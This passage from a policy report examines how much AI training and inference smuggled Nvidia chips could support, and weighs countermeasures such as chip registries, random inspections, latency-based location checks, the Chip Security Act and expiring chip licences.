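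| Stock | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order from a Chinese vendor | 300 | 9 × 10^23 | 0.2% |
| Chips in the Hao Global case | 1,776 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1% |
| Alleged Supermicro diversion | 141,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 87% |
| Median estimate of all smuggling into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 | 4 times |

Grok 4 is now an outdated comparison. Leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, but Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate has held since Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice what 660,000 H100e could supply in 90 days.

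A frontier developer can also work much faster. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has a theoretical training throughput of 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about four days. The same run would take three months on 32,500 H100s, and developers usually need many attempts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a stock of chips as a single machine, but making thousands of chips work as one takes a lot of other equipment. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so each needs a very fast connection to the others. Networking equipment makes up about 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. A complete smuggled server includes the links between its eight or so chips, but the buyer still has to connect the servers to each other.

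Moving data between chips also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates this limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run with present technology. Reaching it would take 6.5 million H100s, ten times the median estimate of the number smuggled into China, so the limit hardly matters to the holder of a diverted stock, though it does matter to the largest developers.

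The chips also need power and a building. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. That is about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At the same ratios, a site for 32,500 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts and cost $1.6 billion. Nvidia's average price for H100s and H200s was about $25,000 through October 2025, so the chips might account for half the cost. The comparison is rough because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips.

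Chip failures also interrupt training runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026), a paper from Google, estimates the average time between interruptions by dividing the average for one chip by the number of chips. It assumes that each chip fails about once a year, a rate it describes as aggressive, so a run on 32,500 chips would be interrupted every 16 minutes. In the paper's simulation of 150,000 chips, a standard training run spent 72% of its time on useful work, while a system that could continue with fewer chips when some were down reached 88%.

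In that simulation, the failed chips come back after a while. Some of a smuggler's failed chips would stay broken, because their owner cannot send them to Nvidia for repair. But even if a tenth of the stock broke for good every year and nobody replaced it, the holder would still get about 82% of the computation that a fully maintained stock would have supplied over four years. The rate of permanent failures would have to be far higher to make the stock useless.

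Skilled staff may be harder to find than spare parts. In June 2025, the company Macrocosmos tried to train a model with 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on computers spread across the internet. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the system collapsed almost at once, partly because of overload and partly because of attacks. The team went back to a model a tenth of the size and ran more than 700 experiments before scaling up again. Training in a single building is easier, but it also requires engineers who have done it before. A government can recruit them, but a criminal group would struggle to.

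The formula also doesn't account for who owns the chips, which may be its most serious omission for estimates of smuggling. The 660,000 H100e belong to an unknown number of companies, universities and resellers. A buyer of 300 chips can do a five-hundredth of a Grok 4 run in 90 days, and the thousands of other chips running elsewhere in the country add little to that. The total matters only if someone can collect the chips in one place or connect them where they are.

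### Training across separate sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres and communities that train a model together over the internet. A government holding diverted chips would be in much the same position as the companies, while a collection of small buyers would be more like the communities.

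Bandwidth between sites limits how fast they can train a model together. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Researchers get around this by making the sites communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500. Compression can reduce traffic further, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them off.

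Training is somewhat less efficient when sites communicate less, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's reading of a 2025 study. By naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one.

If the holder of 32,500 H100s splits them equally between eight buildings, a run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP takes 135 days instead of 90, given the eight-site penalty. Each building holds about 4,100 chips and, at New Carlisle's power per chip, draws a little over 6 megawatts. A holder trying to avoid detection might accept the extra 45 days.

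The largest recent training run completed over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging compressed updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, managed about 82% with a model a seventh of the size.

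Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant, and participants did not have to trust one another. Software scored each contribution by whether it improved the model, and left out those that seemed careless or dishonest. At least 70 participants joined during the run. Holders of small numbers of smuggled chips could in principle pool them the same way, without agreeing on much beyond the software.

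Covenant-72B was a respectable model by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on several other tests. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

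Covenant-72B also took little computation to train. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. By the formula above, 1,000 H100s in one building could do the same work in two weeks.

Covenant's method requires every participant to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out anyone with only a few chips. Macrocosmos avoided this in 2026 by cutting a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts and giving each part to a different machine. Its Orion-100B run used 48 single A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. Cruz reports that it trained about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place. But the company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, having used less computation than one H100 supplies in 90 days at 40% utilisation. At the reported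 speed, the same chips would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Orion-100B is evidence that a large model can be divided this way, but it is little evidence of how good such a model would be after full training.

Google's results are more relevant to a government with several sites. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide. In this version of the method, groups of chips no longer wait for one another, so a breakdown in one group does not hold up the rest. In a simulation of 150,000 chips in eight groups, the cluster spent 98% of its time on useful work.

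The system also works with a mixture of hardware. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two types of Google chip at once. The slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added further speed differences, but the model performed about as well as one trained with all the groups waiting for each other. This matters because a smuggled stock is likely to contain several generations of Nvidia chips bought at different times.

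The same experiments suggest that the eight-site penalty may be smaller than Epoch AI's figure. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, against 70.1% with conventional training. However, test scores are a coarse measure and could miss a modest loss of efficiency. These models are also tiny by frontier standards, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a run a thousand times larger.

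Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that the projects attempting it will gather enough chips this decade. The largest training runs by these projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. At those rates, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest volunteer computing project so far, a protein simulation network called Folding@home, had enough computing power at its peak for a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have matched the previous generation of frontier models.

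This doubt applies less to a government that already controls a large stock of chips. It doesn't have to persuade thousands of strangers to lend it their computers, and it can lay better cables between its sites. Large developers have the same options and still prefer to concentrate their chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt data centres before they resort to this. A holder who fears inspectors or airstrikes might spread their chips out instead.

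### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Many harmful uses of AI require no training run, because the holder of diverted chips can run a model that someone else has already trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. A thief might also copy the weights of a secret model.

The main requirement is memory. Covenant-72B is a convenient example because Lidin and colleagues published its weights and design. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 72 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single chip could hold the model but would have hardly any memory left to run it. Two chips would leave 88 gigabytes free.

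The model uses that space to store data for each conversation. With Covenant-72B's design, this takes about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, or 2.7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens, the longest its chat version was trained to handle. Two H100s can therefore run one copy of the model with about 30 conversations of that length at once, and 1,000 H100s can run 500 copies with 15,000 conversations.

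To produce the next token in each conversation, the chips have to read the model and all the stored conversations from memory. Two H100s can together read about 6.7 trillion bytes per second, which allows at most 44 tokens per second in each conversation. Real systems are slower, but even half that speed is faster than most people read.

Stronger models are often larger. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive but is slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Each copy would therefore need two servers, so 1,000 H100s could run 62 copies. Each copy can serve many users or automated agents at the same time.

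The type of chip matters more for running models than it does in the training formula. An H200 counts as one H100e but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Eight H200s can hold the large model with room to spare, so 1,000 of them could run 125 copies, twice as many as the same number of H100s. Counting in H100e can therefore seriously understate what a stock of newer chips can do once someone has a model to run. Epoch AI has begun to measure this separately with an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

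The line between training and inference has also become less clear. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the scored results. Making the attempts is inference, and it suits scattered chips because each machine can work alone for a while with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines across the internet helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, according to Epoch AI. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. A holder whose chips are too scattered to train a model from scratch could still improve an open-weight one.

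### A fixed stock over time

The relative importance of a diverted stock falls as the rest of the world buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a holder who starts with 3% of it and adds nothing has about 1.2% after one year and 0.5% after two.

The largest data centres have grown even faster. In September 2024, a stock of 100,000 H100s would have matched the world's largest data centre, which was xAI's Colossus 1 according to Epoch AI's records. By mid-2026, the same stock would have been a seventh the size of the New Carlisle data centre.

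But this only helps if the stock is fixed. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smugglers moved three times as much computing power into China in 2025 as in 2024. Smuggling grew slightly faster than world sales, so smuggled chips at least kept their share. Enforcement can lower that share without recovering old chips, but only if it slows the supply of new ones.

Meanwhile, better algorithms let the same chips do more. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a fixed stock of chips can do what would have taken nine times as many at the start. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s supply 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Two years later, the same amount of computation would train a model as good as one that took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

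Estimates of this rate vary a good deal. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3 down to 1.8 times a year.

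At threefold progress, it would take a little over three years before 1,000 H100s could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. At 5.3-fold progress it would take about two years, and at 1.8-fold almost six, by which time many of the chips would have worn out. Whether a shipment of that size ever becomes a serious training risk may therefore depend on the rate of progress, which researchers know only to within a factor of three.

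The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better hardware and competition between suppliers contribute to this decline along with better algorithms, so a holder whose chips stay the same gets only part of the benefit. But some of the decline comes from small models that can now do what only large ones could do before, and these make old chips more useful.

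The holder of a diverted stock doesn't get these improvements automatically, because companies keep some of their methods secret and applying the published ones takes skill. Using open-weight models is easier. Whenever a developer releases a better one, anyone with enough memory to hold it can download it and benefit from other people's research and training compute.

Whether the shrinking share of compute or the growing capability matters more depends on the harm. In a military or commercial rivalry, a country's strength matters mostly in comparison with its opponents'. A government with 0.5% of the world's compute is unlikely to lead such a contest, even if its models are much better than they were two years earlier. For this kind of harm, a regulator can reasonably treat chips lost in the past as a shrinking problem.

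Other harms, such as help with making a pathogen or a government's use of AI to monitor its own population, depend on an absolute level of capability. Large-scale fraud does too, because its victims are ordinary people who may have no AI protecting them. For these purposes, a stock of chips that was harmless when someone diverted it can become dangerous later, with no further smuggling.

Hacking falls in between. An attacker with an old stock of chips gains from every new open-weight model, but so do defenders, who may have used better models to find and fix the same flaws months earlier. Even if large developers reach dangerous capabilities first, that helps only to the extent that defenders act on the warning. A hospital that hasn't updated its software in three years is exposed to whatever the attacker's models can do, even if frontier models are far more capable.

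## Registries, inspections and location checks

Diverted chips can become more dangerous as better open-weight models come out, so early detection matters. Under ordinary export licences, detection can take years. Regulators could detect diversion sooner by keeping a list of who owns each chip, inspecting a random sample from the list and requiring internet checks of each chip's approximate location.

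### A list to check against

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. The manufacturer makes the first entry when the chip leaves the factory, and the owner reports every later sale, move or breakdown. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers this practical because advanced chips all come from a few companies, which can record them before they spread.

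Without such a list, an inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell how many should be there. Jensen Huang said in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But a count covers only the chips that are found, and the suspicion that another 50,000 were missing arose because journalists could compare Nvidia's figure with import records.

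The seller's records may be incomplete too. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), the Megaspeed sales that Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. A registry that relied only on sellers' declarations would have the same gap, so officials would need to compare it with customs data. The registry would also miss many chips sold before it began.

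### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't need to see every chip on the list. Suppose a fraction f of them is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n chips picked at random are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. This gives the chance of finding at least one gap:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same chance takes 29 checks if 10% are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

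The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. A thousand missing chips are 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a stock of a million, so detecting the same loss takes ten times as many checks at the larger owner. If 50,000 of the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported had really been missing, just ten random checks against the import list would have found at least one missing 99% of the time.

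Checking a sample can show that chips are missing, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If 3 of 300 sampled chips are missing, the estimate for the whole stock is about 1%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a stock of 100,000, that is 200 to 2,900 chips, so the inspector would have to follow up with a fuller count.

Shavit developed the sampling idea to catch forbidden training runs on chips that are where they should be, which is a harder problem. In this design, each chip saves a record of the model in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. An inspector who finds the record of a forbidden run on even one chip has evidence against the owner. The calculation is much the same as for missing chips, except that f is the share of chips holding such evidence.

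Shavit calculates that inspecting about 770 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. Covering a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

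Looking for missing chips takes less work. At Shavit's rate, 30 inspectors could check 300 chips a year at each of 100 companies. Shavit considers that rate more likely if owners send their chips to a central site. Inspectors who have to travel between dozens of data centres would probably check fewer.

Spreading the checks over the year also helps. If 1% of the chips are missing, 100 checks a month have a 63% chance of finding a missing chip in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. With the same 300 checks, the inspector will often discover the problem two months sooner than by doing them all at the end of the quarter.

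### Why chips must prove their identity and visits must be a surprise

The calculation only works if a missing chip always fails its check. If the owner can present something else in its place, more checks don't help, because they will all pass. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did this with dummy servers and relabelled serial numbers.

Inspectors can identify a chip more reliably with cryptography. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and enters a matching public key in the registry. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. A dummy server with a false label would fail this check because it has no such key.

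Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so the inspector should also examine it for tampering.

Advance notice makes sampling less effective, even when every chip can prove its identity. Suppose an owner has sold 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and the inspector sends a list of 300 randomly chosen serial numbers a week before the visit. On average, only three of the sold chips will be on the list. The owner can pass the inspection by borrowing back only those three, which may just mean paying for a courier. The inspector should therefore reveal the serial numbers only on arrival and expect to see the chips within hours.

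Owners also need a way to account for broken chips, because some will fail every month. If a written report were enough, a smuggler could falsely report 1,000 smuggled chips as broken. An inspector could instead require owners to keep failed chips until someone has examined them, or to return them to the manufacturer.

### Measuring distance by reply time

Inspections are too expensive to repeat every day, but a chip can answer a message over the internet at almost no cost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an exchange can narrow down where the chip might be.

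A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be nearby.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the signal has covered at most about 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

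A smuggler might use a radio or satellite link, where signals travel about 300 km per millisecond. That raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there still could not reply in time.

A slow reply is much less informative. Cables rarely run in a straight line and busy networks add delays, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer. That shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur could probably rule out Shenzhen. With several landmarks, the regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

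The method works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is in Vietnam, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite systems might be more accurate in such places, though owners might have to install antennas. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS is a poor substitute because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and smugglers can easily fake them.

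Even a perfectly accurate location check doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese company rents it.

### Stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler can't pass the timing check by forwarding the challenge from Malaysia to a chip in China, because the extra distance delays the reply. Stealing the chip's private key is more likely to work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the key could copy it to another device, which could then answer the challenge in the chip's place.

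If the smuggler extracted the keys from 1,000 chips, a single computer in Kuala Lumpur could use them to answer every challenge while the chips ran in Shenzhen. The regulator would receive 1,000 quick, correctly signed replies and have no reason to worry. But an inspector who asked to see any of the chips would find it missing. Regular location checks and occasional random visits are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

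If a laboratory needs several days to extract each key, stealing 1,000 keys is a large project. But a class break could expose the keys of a whole generation of chips at once.

Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic or interfere with their clocks. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks that take repeated measurements, so that an attacker has to deceive most of them at once.

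The easiest way to avoid a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet, so the checks won't work against smugglers unless failing to respond has consequences. O'Gara and colleagues propose that when a measurement can't rule out a forbidden location, the regulator should assume the chip is there. The regulator could also apply this rule to chips that don't respond.

Acting immediately on every silent chip, however, would cause constant false alarms. If 1% of the chips in honest data centres are offline for maintenance on a typical day, an owner of 100,000 chips will have 1,000 silent ones without having sold any. The regulator has to look at how long each chip has been silent and whether many went silent together. It might reasonably give the owner a few weeks to reconnect the chips or explain, then send an inspector and halt further deliveries if the chips aren't there. Data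 centres that stay offline for security reasons would need physical inspections from the start.

### Tests on H100s and Nvidia's own software

The basic exchange already works on chips that Nvidia has sold for years. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of generalist engineers demonstrated it on an H100 with a prototype they built in a few weeks using only off-the-shelf software. Transformer reports that the team used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator might not need to build its own.

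If it does, the cost is modest compared with the price of the chips. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a full system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The institute's researchers think the necessary update to Nvidia's firmware (the software built into a chip) might cost less than $1 million.

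The demonstration showed that an H100 can sign a challenge and reply. It did not test whether someone with the chip in a laboratory could steal its key, or how many false alarms a system covering millions of chips would produce. It also doesn't let regulators find the H100s in China, because their owners have no reason to run the software.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program that customers install on their servers to collect data about the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with the H100's generation and the next two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the newer two can prove their identity cryptographically in this system. It therefore protects less well against an owner who falsifies data from H100s.

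Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, mainly to help customers manage their data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), but did not say whether the software would help against smuggling. Using it was optional at first. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, and on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

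Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during government audits. Nvidia hasn't published how many diverted chips Fleet Intelligence has found, so the software's value against smugglers is unknown.

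### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The definition is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security mechanisms. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that companies could attest to where their chips are. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and one would be enough.

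The law's effect therefore depends heavily on that choice. A company willing to forge a lease will also sign a false statement about its chips. Signals sent by the chip are the hardest option to evade, according to Infobae. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that they were also the cheapest.

The audits also have a weakness. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism follows from the quoted text. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since the definition does not rule out unannounced inspections.

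The bill would also require Commerce to write a rule under which BIS must receive a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The report would also have to cover signs of tampering. If Commerce keeps the repair time short, this comes close to treating a missing confirmation as suspicious.

Rehman compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill:

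| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic security mechanisms | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Write the rule on reporting failures and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the study |

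If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until the end of 2030. By then, many of the chips on sale in 2026 would have worn out. Commerce could act before the deadlines.

The committee's version also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but doesn't require it. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory. Auditors need such a list to sample chips at random, and without one an audit could easily become another count of the chips that are in the building.

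CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, concluded that the bill would impose a new duty on companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing an export licence. This matters because smugglers have often bought chips in countries where no licence was needed. But as worded, the duty applies to new exports and transfers, so it would apparently not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone transferred it.

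According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill doesn't require a kill switch for diverted chips, and it prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. It also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, originally planned to require technology that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported in May 2025.

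By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that month that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a third measure on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

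### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated.

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, says Nvidia told him something different in private. When he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's report on his interview with MIT Technology Review. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

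Former congressional staff told Semafor, in a report relayed by Freedom Bunker, that Nvidia took the opposite position in 2025. They said the company had said location tracking would require entirely new technology and would still be easy to fake. One of them said a committee's staff spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

Foster's account is hard to verify, and it's unclear what Nvidia's representatives thought they could do. Since the bill accepts inspections and written attestations, a company could truthfully say it can comply even if it can't build a tamper-resistant location signal. But Nvidia has also said publicly that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Together with the H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence, this is strong evidence against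 the claim that chips can't report their location at all.

The industry's stronger objection is that nobody has tested such a system on a global scale. O'Gara and colleagues also list scaling to millions of chips and avoiding false alarms as open problems. A false alarm could interrupt deliveries to an honest company, and officials would soon ignore a system that produced too many. The trade associations want global validation before the law takes effect, but they oppose the deployment that would provide it, which the Action Fund calls a Catch-22. Officials could get around this by phasing the system in and using its reports only to choose sites for inspection until they know how often legitimately held chips fail the check.

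Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that location tracking would give hackers new weaknesses to exploit. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued publicly that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". This is a serious objection to remote disabling, because an attacker who gained the regulator's access could shut down a data centre. A location check needs only a signed reply to a random number, so it gives nobody a way to turn chips off. It still adds software that someone has to keep secure, and it reveals roughly where a customer's chips are.

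The companies worry that foreign customers will refuse to buy chips that report their location to the US government. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the tracking proposals appeared, and buyers elsewhere might turn to Huawei. Transformer notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. A company in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's best chips therefore has few alternatives, and proving where its chips are might help it buy more.

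### What an earlier alarm is worth

Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 H100s at the start of every month and sends them all to China. If nobody notices for a year, the buyer diverts 12,000 chips. If new chips instead have to report their location within a month of delivery, and the buyer has another month to explain any missing reports, the seller stops deliveries after two months, when 2,000 chips have gone. The location check prevents five-sixths of the loss, but the chips already diverted remain useful to their new owner.

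Smugglers would probably adapt by ordering more at once. A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check, so any system has to allow time for transport and installation. In the Supermicro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly left for China in about three weeks. With a one-month grace period, the whole batch would have been gone before the first chip was overdue for a check. An alarm about servers from the same buyer's earlier orders might still have stopped the shipments.

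A buyer who loses access can also set up another company. If each new company gets 2,000 chips before the seller cuts it off, a smuggler needs six companies to obtain 12,000. Each one has to find premises, pass the seller's checks and place its orders without attracting attention. This makes smuggling harder, and the seller can make it harder still by keeping first orders small until location checks show that the buyer's chips are where they should be.

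These measures depend on sellers acting on warnings. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, cites shipping records showing that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips reached the company over the following eight months. Blocking direct sales isn't enough if server makers and distributors can still deliver. They would all need to check the same registry before each shipment and refuse buyers whose earlier chips are missing.

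Early discovery can allow investigators to recover chips that are still in a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore, where the local police may help. The reply time from a location check won't identify the building, so investigators would also need shipping records or an informant. Once the chips are running in China, the regulator may have no way to stop them, even if it knows all their serial numbers.

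## Chips that need renewed permission to run

Manufacturers could build AI chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission to run. Researchers call this offline licensing, because a chip can check its permission without an internet connection. A regulator who knew that 10,000 such chips had gone to the wrong country could stop them by not renewing their permission. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require offline licensing, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that current AI chips don't have it.

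### From signature to shutdown

According to O'Gara and colleagues, a licensing system has three parts: the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a way to stop or slow the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how they would fit together:

1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants an allowance of use. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 ticks of the chip's internal clock, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion ticks a second. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
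2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, then checks that the file names this chip and has a higher licence number than any it has used before.
3. If the file passes, the chip stores the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it gets another valid licence.

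The signature prevents forgery. The chip's identity number stops an owner from using one licence on more than one chip, and the licence number stops them from using the same licence twice on one chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers expiring licences the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the holder of a stolen chip controls what reaches it and could block a command to switch off. A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the regulator renews it, so the holder can't keep it running by blocking messages.

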